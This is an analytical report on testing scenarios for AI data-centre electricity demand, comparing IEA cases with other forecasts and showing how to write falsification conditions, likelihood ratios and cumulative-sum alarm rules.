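Because the cases share a model, a reader can trace the differences between them. In 2035 the High Efficiency Case uses about 19% less electricity than the Base Case. Its PUE is 1.13 instead of 1.21, which lowers electricity use by about 7%. Cutting the remainder by a further 13% or so must come from better software, chips and operations. A reader who expects software to improve faster can change the 13% figure and recalculate.

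The same case also makes the doubtful assumption that demand for AI stays fixed while the cost of running it falls. Spencer and colleagues themselves point out that people use AI more as it gets cheaper and more capable, an effect called the Jevons paradox. None of the cases covers high efficiency with higher demand, even though that combination is ordinary.

The scenarios for 2030 range from 700 to 1,250 TWh. Even the lowest, Headwinds, requires growth of about 9% a year from 2024, close to the 10% a year of the previous decade. Between 2005 and 2015, data-centre electricity use grew by only 3% a year, because operators moved work into efficient large sites. At that rate from 2025 onwards, the world's data centres would use about 560 TWh in 2030, well below the lowest case. The equipment already on order is one good reason to doubt that growth will be that slow again. Still, a reader could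 easily mistake the lowest case for the worst outcome a turbine seller could face.

### One dated narrative

By contrast, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, follows mostly one course of events in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works there, had taken a similar approach in *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. This form is good at showing the order of events, which may determine who still has time to react. A grid of yes-or-no conditions can record that chips are scarce and that AI speeds up research, but not which happened first. Dates also let critics start checking the scenario early.

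But each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true as written, even though readers tend to find detailed stories more convincing. If a story depends on ten events and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 35% chance. A single story also doesn't show which events the ending depends on and which could change without affecting it.

The AI Futures Project separated its forecast of computing capacity from its other predictions about AI progress. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a later scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on that forecast and notes that it does not depend on the other predictions. So a planner can use the capacity figures without accepting those predictions. The figures are much higher than any in the IEA's cases.

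### Why 435 GW and 465 TWh disagree

According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project expected in 2025 that the world would have 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh that year, an average draw of 53 GW, so at first sight the forecasts differ by a factor of eight.

Part of the gap arises because 435 GW is capacity and 53 GW is average use. At the usual average load of 60–80%, the IEA's figure corresponds to between 66 and 88 GW of capacity, which shrinks the gap to a factor of five to six and a half. Europe 2031 doesn't specify whether the 435 GW includes cooling, but it compares its figures with a present capacity of about 30 GW, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for whole sites. If the 435 GW covers only computing equipment, the gap is wider.

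The rest of the difference between the forecasts comes from growth. Going from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 435 GW at the end of 2030 requires growth of 71% a year, while reaching 66 to 88 GW requires 17–24%. The higher forecast would mean building 405 GW of new sites in five years.

The memory limit makes that harder. If memory factories can supply at most 25 GW of servers a year through 2027, and whole sites draw 1.3 times as much power as their computing equipment, capacity could reach about 95 GW by the end of 2027. The other 340 GW would have to be added over the next three years, at 113 GW a year, which is three and a half times the maximum rate of the previous two years. A new memory factory takes about two years to open, so factory construction on a very large scale would have to be under way soon, and a planner can check whether it is.

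Europe 2031 forecasts somewhat slower growth, to about 370 GW by 2031. It assumes that AI compute now grows 2.2-fold a year and that this will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If the growth factor falls by the same proportion each year, 30 GW becomes 376 GW after five years, so the starting capacity and the two growth factors almost completely determine the forecast.

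The initial growth factor of 2.2 is the most doubtful input. It is close to Epoch AI's estimate that installed AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, but power should grow more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Europe 2031 itself distinguishes the two measures, putting China's share of world AI compute at 11.5% by power and only about 5% by computing capacity. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025. Starting from 1.5 instead of 2.2, with the same slowdown to 1.25, gives 144 GW and removes most of the disagreement with the IEA.

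Europe 2031 checks its total of 370 GW against supply. It estimates that some 700 EUV machines could produce 780–870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards, or about 390–430 GW if half their capacity went to AI chips. It also identifies memory and advanced packaging as separate bottlenecks but doesn't calculate a limit for either. At 60–80% load, 370 GW would use between 1,900 and 2,600 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres use four years later in the IEA's Lift-Off Case.

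The IEA's lower figure may be too low, because its model uses industry shipment projections, which will fall short if manufacturers underestimate demand. But the higher forecasts also support each other less than they seem to. Europe 2031 draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's work, and CFG used the same group's projections as an upper bound for the size of training runs, so an error in that group's work would carry over to the other two.

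### Whether to attach probabilities

The IEA assigns no probabilities to its four cases. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, not about which was most likely. It is reasonable to fear that a busy manager who is told one scenario has a 60% chance and another 5% will read the first and skip the second.

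A detailed scenario has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so a probability of 20% must refer to a group of similar futures, and the forecaster has to define which futures belong to it. If the probabilities of four scenarios add up to 100%, they leave nothing for the catch-all, the possibility that none of the four is right. There is also no record of past AI booms from which to calculate frequencies.

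The argument for assigning probabilities is that people who act on scenarios can't avoid weighing them. Suppose the memory factory would earn $10 billion if demand stays strong and lose $6 billion if it doesn't. Building makes sense on average only if the chance of strong demand is above 37.5%. A company that builds on those terms has in effect judged that it is, and leaving the number unwritten only prevents colleagues from arguing with it. Without numbers, readers also invent their own, usually by treating the middle case as the forecast, which the label "Base Case" encourages. Spencer and colleagues come close to giving odds anyway when they write that bottlenecks are reducing the likelihood of more aggressive near-term scenarios, but they don't say how likely those scenarios were before or are now.

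Dewar and colleagues instead assign a probability to the failure of each assumption. When a list of vulnerable assumptions gets too long, they rank the assumptions by importance multiplied by the chance of failing before the horizon. They also warn against cutting the list too eagerly. Planners once thought the Soviet threat in Europe was very unlikely to disappear, so they might have cut the assumption that it would persist.

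In the running example, the objections to probabilities apply mostly to stories, and much less to ranges of the measured quantity. Electricity use in 2030 will be below 700 TWh, between 700 and 1,250 TWh, or above 1,250 TWh, whatever the cause, even one nobody thought of. A planner can give each range a probability and use the stories, without probabilities, to explain how electricity use might reach each range.

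It also helps to give each assumption a probability, but multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the assumptions are independent. Four independent assumptions that each have an 80% chance of holding have a 41% chance of all holding. These assumptions are not independent, because a memory shortage would cut shipments of new servers and also give owners a reason to keep old ones running. Two assumptions could then fail together while the total hardly changed.

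## Writing conditions that would prove a scenario wrong

Many scenario planners would object that a scenario can't be wrong, because it only describes something that could happen. If a scenario has the world's data centres using 635 TWh in 2027 and they actually use 560, they still could have used 635. By this argument, anyone who asks for a falsification condition has mistaken a scenario for a forecast.

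The argument holds for claims about what could happen, but not for the beliefs behind an investment. A memory maker that builds a factory has to believe more than that high demand is possible, and evidence can count against that belief.

### What can fail in a scenario

A company that acts on a scenario may be relying on an assumption, such as that memory chips stay scarce through 2027. It may be relying on a conditional claim, such as that electricity use will follow the path to 950 TWh in 2030 if memory and grid connections stay scarce and investors keep paying. Or it may only need this scenario to be more likely than a slower one.

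Assumptions are the easiest to test. If memory becomes plentiful in the spring of 2027, the assumption was false, however much electricity data centres use that year. The conditional claim is more awkward, because it applies only while all the assumptions hold:

| | Electricity use follows the path | Electricity use leaves the path |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | The conditional claim survives | The conditional claim fails |
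| An assumption fails | The number is right for the wrong reason | Nobody has tested the conditional claim |

Authors who never check their assumptions can always place themselves in the bottom row, because something always differs from the plan and they can blame a miss on it. Testing the assumptions separately prevents this and also identifies the case at the bottom left.

One result rarely settles a comparison between scenarios. A low figure for 2027 makes the slower scenario more likely, but how much more depends on how surprising the figure would be under each scenario.

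### Popper and the bundle of assumptions

The demand for a possible refutation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would contradict it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because astronomers watching the 1919 eclipse could have found that the sun did not bend starlight by the predicted amount. He thought Marx's theory had also made testable predictions, but that when they failed, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

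The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, and in 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general. People can keep any belief if they are willing to change enough of their others. If the IEA publishes a 2027 figure of 560 TWh, at least one of the assumptions behind the scenario or the measurement is false, but the figure alone doesn't show which. Investors may have lost interest, operators may have retired old servers early, new servers may have sat half idle, or the IEA may have undercounted.

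In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), the psychologist Paul Meehl listed the parts of the bundle that a prediction depends on: the theory itself, auxiliary theories, working instruments, the right starting conditions and the assumption that nothing else interferes. In the running example, the instrument is the IEA's count, and an error in that count can make the scenario fail a test it should have passed.

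Planners can at least narrow down the cause of an error by testing each factor in the product separately. If shipments in 2027 match the scenario and the total is still low, the error is in how hard the servers run, how long owners keep them, the overhead or the count.

### When to accept a rescue

Defending a theory after a failed prediction is sometimes right. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune where the calculations put it. Mercury strayed too, so they proposed another planet and named it Vulcan. It did not exist, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit.

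The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists normally protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. He judged these adjustments by whether they led to new predictions that came true. Meehl added that a theory is worth defending if its earlier risky predictions succeeded. By that standard, there is little reason yet to defend scenarios for AI infrastructure. The IEA projected 2025's growth correctly, but that success covers only one year.

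Suppose the 2027 figure is 540 TWh and the forecasters explain that servers arrived on time but waited in storage for grid connections. Under Lakatos's rule, they could keep the scenario if they also predict that server shipments matched the scenario and that use will rise by 34% in 2028, to the scenario's 726 TWh, once the servers are running. If use doesn't rise that much, they can't save the scenario with another explanation.

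The excuse that people read the scenario and changed course is harder to judge. A government that reads about a coming power shortage may speed up grid connections, and then the shortage never arrives. Reactions to a scenario can also make it come true. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies adopted it as a timetable because any firm that fell behind would lose to its rivals. A scenario that companies use as a target can therefore pass its tests even if its account of the causes is wrong. Authors who want to claim that their warning worked should name in advance the decision that would have to change.

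### The parts of a usable condition

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes what forecasters call the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future perfectly should be able to answer a forecasting question without asking what it means. "If investment slows" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whose investment, compared with when, and by how much.

A condition that passes needs an indicator, a publisher, a threshold and a date. It should also state what the result would refute and what the authors or users will then do, and it should rule out the likely excuses. These are three vague conditions rewritten for the memory maker, with illustrative thresholds:

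| Vague version | Indicator and publisher | Threshold and date | What it refutes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If investment slows" | Capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, from their quarterly accounts | 2027 total below the 2026 total, in accounts published by 31 March 2028 | Investors keep paying for construction | The authors withdraw the path to 950 TWh, and the company reconsiders the factory's second stage |
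| "If the memory shortage eases" | Contract price of server memory, from the market-research firm TrendForce | Below half its early-2026 level in any quarter up to the end of 2027 | Memory stays scarce through 2027 | The authors recalculate the path without a memory limit |
| "If projects run late" | IT power at the 99 sites on Epoch AI's late-2026 list | Under 80% of what Epoch AI then projected for the end of 2027, in its data on 31 March 2028 | Sites get power when their chips arrive | The company agrees later deliveries with buyers before adding equipment |

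The likely excuse in the first row is that machines got cheaper. That would be fair, since a fall in memory prices would cut spending without cutting construction. But the excuse could count only if Epoch AI's estimate of the AI chip power shipped in 2027 exceeds its estimate for 2026.

The memory price is only a proxy, because the high-bandwidth memory in AI servers sells under private contracts, and its price could stay high while ordinary server memory gets cheaper. The condition in the third row names the 99 sites because Epoch AI keeps adding to its list, and newly discovered sites could otherwise hide delays at the old ones.

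Each condition also needs a rule for revisions. The IEA may change its 2027 figure for years afterwards, so scenario writers have to say which edition counts. They have to decide separately how many bad readings should raise an alarm, because that depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

### How strong a result would be

A condition can have all these parts and still be nearly worthless, if the result is about as likely when the scenario is right as when it is wrong. The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio:

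> P(result | A) ÷ P(result | B)

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result if scenario A is right, divided by its chance if scenario B is right. If the ratio is 1, the result doesn't help a planner choose between them. To update, the planner multiplies the prior odds of A against B by the ratio.

Path B rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, and path A rises more slowly, to 700 TWh. Suppose about two-thirds of published figures fall within 10% of the truth. The test each year is whether the published figure falls below a threshold midway between the two paths in percentage terms.

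| Year | Path A (TWh) | Path B (TWh) | Threshold (TWh) | Chance of a lower figure if A is right | Chance if B is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 562 | 635 | 597 | 73% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 2028 | 604 | 726 | 662 | 82% | 18% | 4.6 |
| 2029 | 650 | 830 | 735 | 89% | 11% | 8.0 |

A planner who thinks path B is twice as likely as path A gives B a probability of 67%. If the 2027 figure is below the threshold, that probability falls to about 43%, so the planner still can't tell which path is right. The same result for 2029 lowers it to 20%, but the 2029 figure will probably not appear until the spring of 2030, less than a year before the horizon.

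The specimen scenario at the start of this report does badly by this standard. It came with a promise to withdraw it if the 2027 figure was below 580 or above 690 TWh. With a 10% error in that figure, the scenario would be withdrawn almost 40% of the time even if true use was exactly 635 TWh. If true use was on the slower path, the scenario would still be kept about 35% of the time.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. A 2029 figure below 680 TWh has only a 2% chance under path B and a 67% chance under path A, a ratio of about 29. The drawback is that if path A, the slower path, is right, the figure would still not fall below 680 TWh a third of the time.

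Better measurement helps more. The percentage gap between the paths grows roughly in proportion to the years since 2025, so halving the error in 2027 separates them as well as waiting until 2029. One simple way to reduce the error is to test growth since 2025, using figures for both years from the same IEA edition. If the agency's method misses 10% of consumption in both years, the omission cancels out.

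Scenarios can be tested sooner when their forecasts are further apart. The IEA's Lift-Off Case reaches about 1,250 TWh in 2030, which implies 708 TWh in 2027 on a steady path, compared with 562 TWh on the slower path. A 2027 figure on either side of the midpoint would favor the scenario on that side with a likelihood ratio of 7, nearly as strong as the 2029 test above.

The widest disagreement in the previous section is even easier to test. At the growth rates worked out there, AI capacity at the end of 2027 would be 88 GW on the AI Futures Project's forecast and 41 to 46 GW on the IEA's. Epoch AI's chip estimates have about twice the error assumed above, but a total below 64 GW would still be roughly 15 times more likely on the IEA's path than on the AI Futures Project's.

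These ratios compare only two scenarios. A 2027 figure of 450 TWh would overwhelmingly favour path A, but the sensible conclusion would be that both scenarios are wrong (the catch-all).

### Breaking scenarios into forecasting questions

A planner who can't wait for 2029 can look for other indicators that would distinguish the scenarios sooner. Scoblic and Tetlock propose clusters of short-term questions, each precise enough to pass the clairvoyance test, whose answers together show which scenario is emerging. They want the questions in a cluster to be varied, so that nobody gives too much weight to a single sign. They also prefer questions whose answers could disprove a hypothesis, partly because people who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence for it everywhere.

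They illustrate the idea with four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, the most favourable of which is "Triumphant China". Their questions for it include whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened, and official growth for 2023 was a little over 5%. But hardly anyone expected growth above 10% even if China was heading for that scenario, so the answer "no" had a likelihood ratio near 1. A "yes" to either question would have supported the scenario, but a "no" did almost nothing to refute it.

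The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a version of the idea on its forecasting platform, Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) wrote three scenarios for 2025 by combining rising or falling tension between the United States and China with a booming or declining AI industry. They dropped the combination of falling tension and decline as unlikely. They then broke each scenario into near-term trends, which they called predictors, and chose statistics to measure them. They measured tension between the two countries using trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

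Foretell's roughly 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, predicted each statistic. Page and colleagues calculated how far each prediction departed from a mechanical projection of past data by dividing the difference by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For example, the crowd expected trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection, whose interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9. The departures for the four measures of tension averaged 0.6 toward more tension.

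Two of the three scenarios include rising tension, so observing it could count against the third but couldn't distinguish between those two. Page and colleagues found the two closely matched and looked to commercial investment in AI to decide between them. The departure on that measure was only 0.2.

Their table also shows how easily one statistic can dominate a total. Remote jobs for software engineers had a departure of 5.2 during a pandemic, and a growing remote economy was a sign of the scenario that Page and colleagues considered least likely. Summing the departures would have put that scenario far ahead. They decided against computing a total because errors in choosing and weighting the statistics would grow with each step.

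CSET later checked the forecasts for the first 16 such questions to resolve and published the results as *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*. CSET notes that some questions stayed open during the period they asked about, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer. The check measured the crowd's accuracy on individual statistics, not whether those statistics can distinguish the scenarios.

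The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studied how to choose questions in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Its researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate. A team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, checking each draft for ways it could resolve "yes" if the intended event hadn't happened or "no" if it had. The same check is worth making for any falsification condition.

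Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Multiplying the two gives the value of information, which is how much a person expects their belief to change when they learn the answer. By a simple version of this measure, the 735 TWh threshold for 2029 is the better choice in the running example with even starting odds. It changes the planner's probabilities by 39 percentage points on average, compared with 32 for the stricter 680 TWh threshold. A figure below the stricter threshold would be stronger evidence, but it is less likely.

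Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. This comparison somewhat favors the interview questions, because the platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. Even the best question was expected to remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and one about revenue from AI was expected to remove under 2%.

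These numbers also describe what eight people, who spent at most a minute on each question, expected to learn. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) should help, because it has put four of the questions online and asks forecasters to estimate the risk of extinction both if an event happens and if it doesn't. This leaves a dated record of which events they said would change their minds.

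Weak questions can add up to a stronger test if they are independent. Three results for 2027 with a ratio of 2.7 each would give a combined ratio of about 20, better than the single test in 2029. But chip shipments, installed power and the IEA's electricity estimate are not independent, because the IEA and Epoch AI both work from chip and server sales, so an error in the sales figures may make all three wrong. Cloud companies' own reports of their electricity use would be a better third indicator, although they arrive late.

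### RAND's triggers

The 2026 RAND report recommends reassessment triggers and gives two examples. One is AI systems completing several-week software projects without help. The other is AI systems having "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind scenarios in which advanced AI arrives late.

Both examples name an indicator and the assumptions at stake, which is more than most scenarios do, but they don't specify a date or who would publish the measurement. Somebody would also have to decide how many projects count, how often the system may fail, and whether 50% refers to tasks, hours or spending. The researchers think the AI companies are best placed to measure the automation of research. If those companies published the measurement, they would have a commercial interest in the result.

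Later in the same report, the researchers warn against treating indicators as trip wires. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people later dispute what they mean, so their table of indicators has none. For investment in computing, the table lists the cost of training runs and whether larger runs still produce better systems, but it doesn't specify a cost or an amount of improvement.

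The warning makes more sense for policy than for the claims in a scenario. A government can't know in 2026 which law it will need when AI passes some test, and past milestones changed policy very little. But authors can promise to withdraw an assumption at a certain threshold without promising that anyone will act. If people will argue about what a result means once they know it, authors have a reason to settle its meaning beforehand.

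### A forum forecast of a slowdown

Some of the most specific warning signs for AI infrastructure come from internet forums. Forum estimates put the largest system for training one AI model at about 22 MW in 2022, 150 MW in 2024 and 900 MW in 2026. Another sixfold increase would bring it to about 5 GW in 2028. One forecaster suggested that if nobody is willing to start building 5 GW training systems in 2027–2028, observers could conclude then, rather than in 2030, that growth in computing is slowing. The forecaster thought this was possible but not especially likely.

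The reasoning behind such forecasts is mainly financial. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a "transformative commercial success" by then. Without a revenue figure to define that success, almost any outcome could be said to fit the forecast.

The 5 GW sign has a threshold and a date, but it is ambiguous about what counts as one system. Developers can train a model across several sites if the connections between them are fast enough. Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* expects Anthropic to have 10 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2027, and considers the same total possible for OpenAI. A company could have that much without a single 5 GW training system. A tighter version might read:

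> We will drop the assumption that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year until 2030 if, on 31 December 2028, Epoch AI's data show no site, or group of linked sites meant for a single training run, with at least 5 GW of total power built or under construction.

Even this version gives only weak evidence of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of finding no such system is 95% if growth is slowing and 50% if it isn't, since developers may get the extra computing from better chips or longer runs. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.9. Finding such a system would be much stronger evidence that growth is continuing, because on these guesses it is ten times as likely in that case as in a slowdown.

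## Tracking the indicators and revising the scenarios

A falsification condition only helps if someone later checks events against its original wording. Authors who quietly edit a scenario as news arrives will always seem to have been roughly right. They can prevent this by following a routine, mostly bookkeeping, in the years after publication.

### Freezing the text and logging the readings

On the day of publication, the authors give someone outside the team a dated copy that the team can no longer change. They then start a log in which each entry records a reading, its publisher and edition, the value the scenario implied, and what the agreed rule required. Uneventful readings belong in the log too, because a list of alarms alone doesn't show how often the scenario held up.

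The log records which edition each figure comes from because published figures change. The IEA's 485 TWh for 2025, for example, is an early estimate, and later editions may well revise it. The log keeps both the first figure and the corrected one, and the rule applies to whichever was chosen beforehand.

When a scenario or its thresholds have to change, the authors publish a numbered revision that gives the change and the reason, and keep the old version available. Readers should be able to tell whether the authors got new data, found a mistake or changed their minds. New thresholds apply only to readings that nobody has seen yet.

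The running example already needs a revision. As the previous section showed, measurement error alone would lead its authors to withdraw it almost 40% of the time. They might write:

> In version 2 (December 2026), we keep the path to 950 TWh in 2030. If the 2027 figure is below 580 or above 690 TWh, we will now review the scenario instead of withdrawing it, because a 10% error would often push a correct scenario outside that range. We will withdraw the scenario if the 2029 figure is below 680 or above 1,015 TWh in the latest IEA edition available on 30 June 2030. Nobody had published a figure for 2027 when we made this change.

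If the path is right, a 10% error gives each new threshold only about a 2% chance of causing a withdrawal. But the test now comes six months before the horizon, which is too late for almost everyone who has to build something.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A reading is a false alarm if it triggers the rule when the scenario is right, and a missed alarm if it fails to trigger the rule when the scenario is wrong. With the same data, a planner can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other, as happened with the stricter threshold for 2029 in the previous section.

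The right balance depends on the cost of each error. The memory maker's factory makes sense on average only if the chance of strong demand is above 37.5%. Suppose strong demand means the path to 950 TWh, and the company initially thinks this is twice as likely as the slower path to 700 TWh. It should then stop building only if new evidence favours the slower path by a ratio of at least 3.3. A 2027 figure below the midpoint favours it by a ratio of only 2.7, so the company should carry on building. The same result for 2028 would raise the ratio to 4.6, which is enough, but the IEA will probably publish that figure in spring 2029, after the factory has opened.

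A company can act on much weaker evidence when the response is easy. Asking customers to confirm their orders takes a few days' work, and the company can tolerate doing it unnecessarily several times a year. Cancelling equipment is expensive, so it should wait for better evidence. One indicator can therefore have two triggers, an early one for a review and a later one for the expensive decision.

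### The cumulative-sum rule

A single high reading may be noise, but several moderately high readings in a row probably aren't. The statistician Ewan Page proposed a way to add up such excesses in 1954, for factory inspectors who needed to notice when a production process had drifted:

> S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − expected − slack)

Here x(t) is the latest reading and "expected" is the value the scenario implies. S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. The slack is a small allowance that keeps trivial excesses from piling up. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long run of low readings can't offset a later rise. The planner raises an alarm when S(t) passes a limit chosen in advance. To watch for a slowdown, the planner keeps a second total with x(t) and the expected value swapped.

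Suppose the memory maker tracks quarterly growth in the power of AI servers shipped. The 17% a year estimated earlier for the IEA's Base Case is about 4% a quarter. The company wants to know if growth has risen to 6% a quarter, or 26% a year. A common choice for the slack is half the difference, here one percentage point, and the company sets the limit at 6. These readings are invented:

| Quarter | Growth (%) | Growth − 4 − 1 | S |
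|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2027 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Q2 2027 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Q3 2027 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Q4 2027 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q1 2028 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 2028 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Q3 2028 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Q4 2028 | 7 | 2 | 7 (alarm) |

The highest reading, 8% in the second quarter of 2027, does not trigger the alarm, and the weak quarter after it offsets it. A large delivery that went out a few weeks early would produce the same pattern. A reading of 7% triggers the alarm at the end of 2028, because growth has by then been above 4% for five quarters in a row.

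The limit sets the balance between the two kinds of error. If the readings typically miss the true value by two percentage points, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives:

| Limit | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in detecting 6% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 years | 13 months |
| 6 | 30 years | 19 months |
| 8 | 84 years | 25 months |

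An average of ten years between false alarms still means about a 30% chance of at least one between 2027 and 2030. With a limit of 6, the chance is about 10%. These figures are a rough guide, because real errors in shipment data depend on the same price estimates from one quarter to the next and so are not independent.

The rule works much less well for electricity consumption, the quantity in the running example. The IEA's annual figures will provide only four more readings before the end of 2030, those for 2026 to 2029. Suppose consumption is on the slower path, growing at 7.6% a year instead of 14.4%. With a slack of 3.4 points, half the difference between the two rates, the total for a slowdown rises by 3.4 points a year. It passes a limit of 8 with the third reading, the figure for 2028, which arrives in the spring of 2029. A limit of 5 would trigger the alarm a year earlier, but a single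 reading of growth below 6% would then also trigger it, and the rule is meant to keep the planner from reacting to single readings.

It makes more sense to use a quarterly indicator for early warning and the annual figure to confirm the warning. This works only if the quarterly indicator measures what the planner thinks it measures.

### What the Texas grid queue measures

Connection queues look like an ideal early indicator because a company has to request a grid connection years before it uses any electricity, and grid operators count the requests. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests from large users for about 63 GW in December 2024, according to Spencer and colleagues, and about three-quarters of these were for data centres. The queue grew to 130 GW four months later, over 230 GW by January 2026, and reportedly about 474 GW by August 2026, more than five times the state's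 record peak demand of 85 GW.

Little of the 474 GW queue in Texas can be built soon. Even if Texas got all of the 120 GW that the world may add by the end of the decade, three-quarters of the queue would remain unbuilt.

Some requests are speculative. A developer may apply before it has a customer, a loan or even the land, because a place in the queue is valuable and may cost little compared with the project. Others are duplicates, filed by a company that wants one data centre and intends to build it wherever it gets power first. Duplicates lengthen the wait, which leads companies to file more of them. If 20 companies each want one 1 GW site and each apply in three places, the queue is 60 GW. If the longer wait then leads each company to apply in three more places, the queue doubles to 120 GW, although the companies still want only 20 GW in total.

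A cumulative-sum rule would raise an alarm on the Texas figures almost at once. The alarm would be correct in that requests have grown faster, but the planner could not infer from it how much demand had grown.

Reforms by governments and grid operators also change the queue. Texas reportedly paused approvals of data centres in August 2026. During a pause, requests can't leave the queue through approval. Developers may file more of them to be ready when the pause ends, or they may give up and go elsewhere. Many other grid operators now ask for larger payments up front, which can shrink a queue sharply while real demand keeps rising. Forecasters should record a reform like this in the log, stop applying the old rule, and restart the total at zero with a new expected value.

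The reforms can also make other indicators less reliable. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian article on the IEA's latest outlook, reports that new connection rules favour sites that bring their own source of power. This gives developers a reason to announce a gas plant whether or not they will build one. Plans for such plants have grown very fast. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary on the IEA's April 2026 report, gives 70 GW of proposed generation at data-centre sites, of which 5.6 GW was under construction. By August, according to Portfolio, developers in the United States alone were planning about 180 GW of gas plants for data centres. The two counts may not cover the same projects, and neither is a good estimate of how much capacity will run. Spencer and colleagues expect only 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030.

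Construction is a better indicator because it is expensive to fake. A developer who wants one data centre won't clear land and pour foundations in four places. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, and Asianet Newsable reports that their estimated capacity had grown tenfold in 24 months to 17 GW by September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW once all are complete. Satellite counts give less warning than a queue, because a site appears only after somebody has decided to build it. A planner who needs more warning could still use the queue but count only requests that have passed planning approval, which ERCOT's data list separately.

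### Did the IEA's Base Case pass a test?

The IEA revised its data-centre cases in April 2026, a year after first publishing them. The Base Case for 2030 rose from 945 to 950 TWh. Spencer and colleagues moved the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case in the near term and suggested that consumption after 2030 could be even higher than they had thought. The Headwinds and High Efficiency cases changed little but now diverge from the Base Case somewhat later. The IEA had estimated that consumption grew 17% in 2025, in line with its projection.

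On a favourable reading, the projection passed a test. Extending the previous decade's growth of about 10% a year would have given an estimate for 2025 that was much too low. *The IEA Weighs in*, whose author peer-reviewed the first edition, takes the nearly unchanged total as a sign that the demand behind the boom remains strong. The revision also followed some of the good practice described above by naming the case that changed and giving reasons.

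The less favourable reading is that the cases are wide enough to absorb almost any news. If each case had grown at a steady rate from 415 TWh in 2024, consumption in 2025 would have been:

| Case | Growth a year | 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 9% | 453 |
| Base | 15% | 476 |
| Lift-Off | 20% | 499 |

The estimate of 485 TWh falls between the Base and Lift-Off cases. With a 10% error, the likelihood ratio between those two is almost exactly 1, so the estimate doesn't help choose between them. It favours the Base Case over Headwinds by a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Comparing growth rates gives a better test because some errors cancel. Growth of 17% looks hard to reconcile with Headwinds, but it is nearly halfway between the rates in the other two cases.

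The IEA also checked its projection against its own estimate of consumption, which it derives mainly from server shipments using the same model that made the projection. If the shipment forecast was right, the electricity estimate would therefore tend to agree with the projection. Electricity use by the four largest cloud companies provides a partial outside check, but only for 2024, when they used 110 TWh, about a quarter of the world total.

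Between the two editions, planned spending jumped, the price of memory soared, and the Texas queue multiplied. These developments have opposing effects, so it is quite possible that they cancelled out. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that the investment and the growing pipelines seem to justify a higher Base Case, but they explain that financial and physical obstacles persuaded them not to change it. The explanation is sensible, but without a threshold agreed in 2025, nobody outside the agency can say how much investment would have changed their minds.

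The evidence from 2025 counts against the slow case, so the framework was testable. But that evidence gives almost no support to the particular path to 950 TWh, and a planner who treats the revision as confirming that number is reading too much into it.

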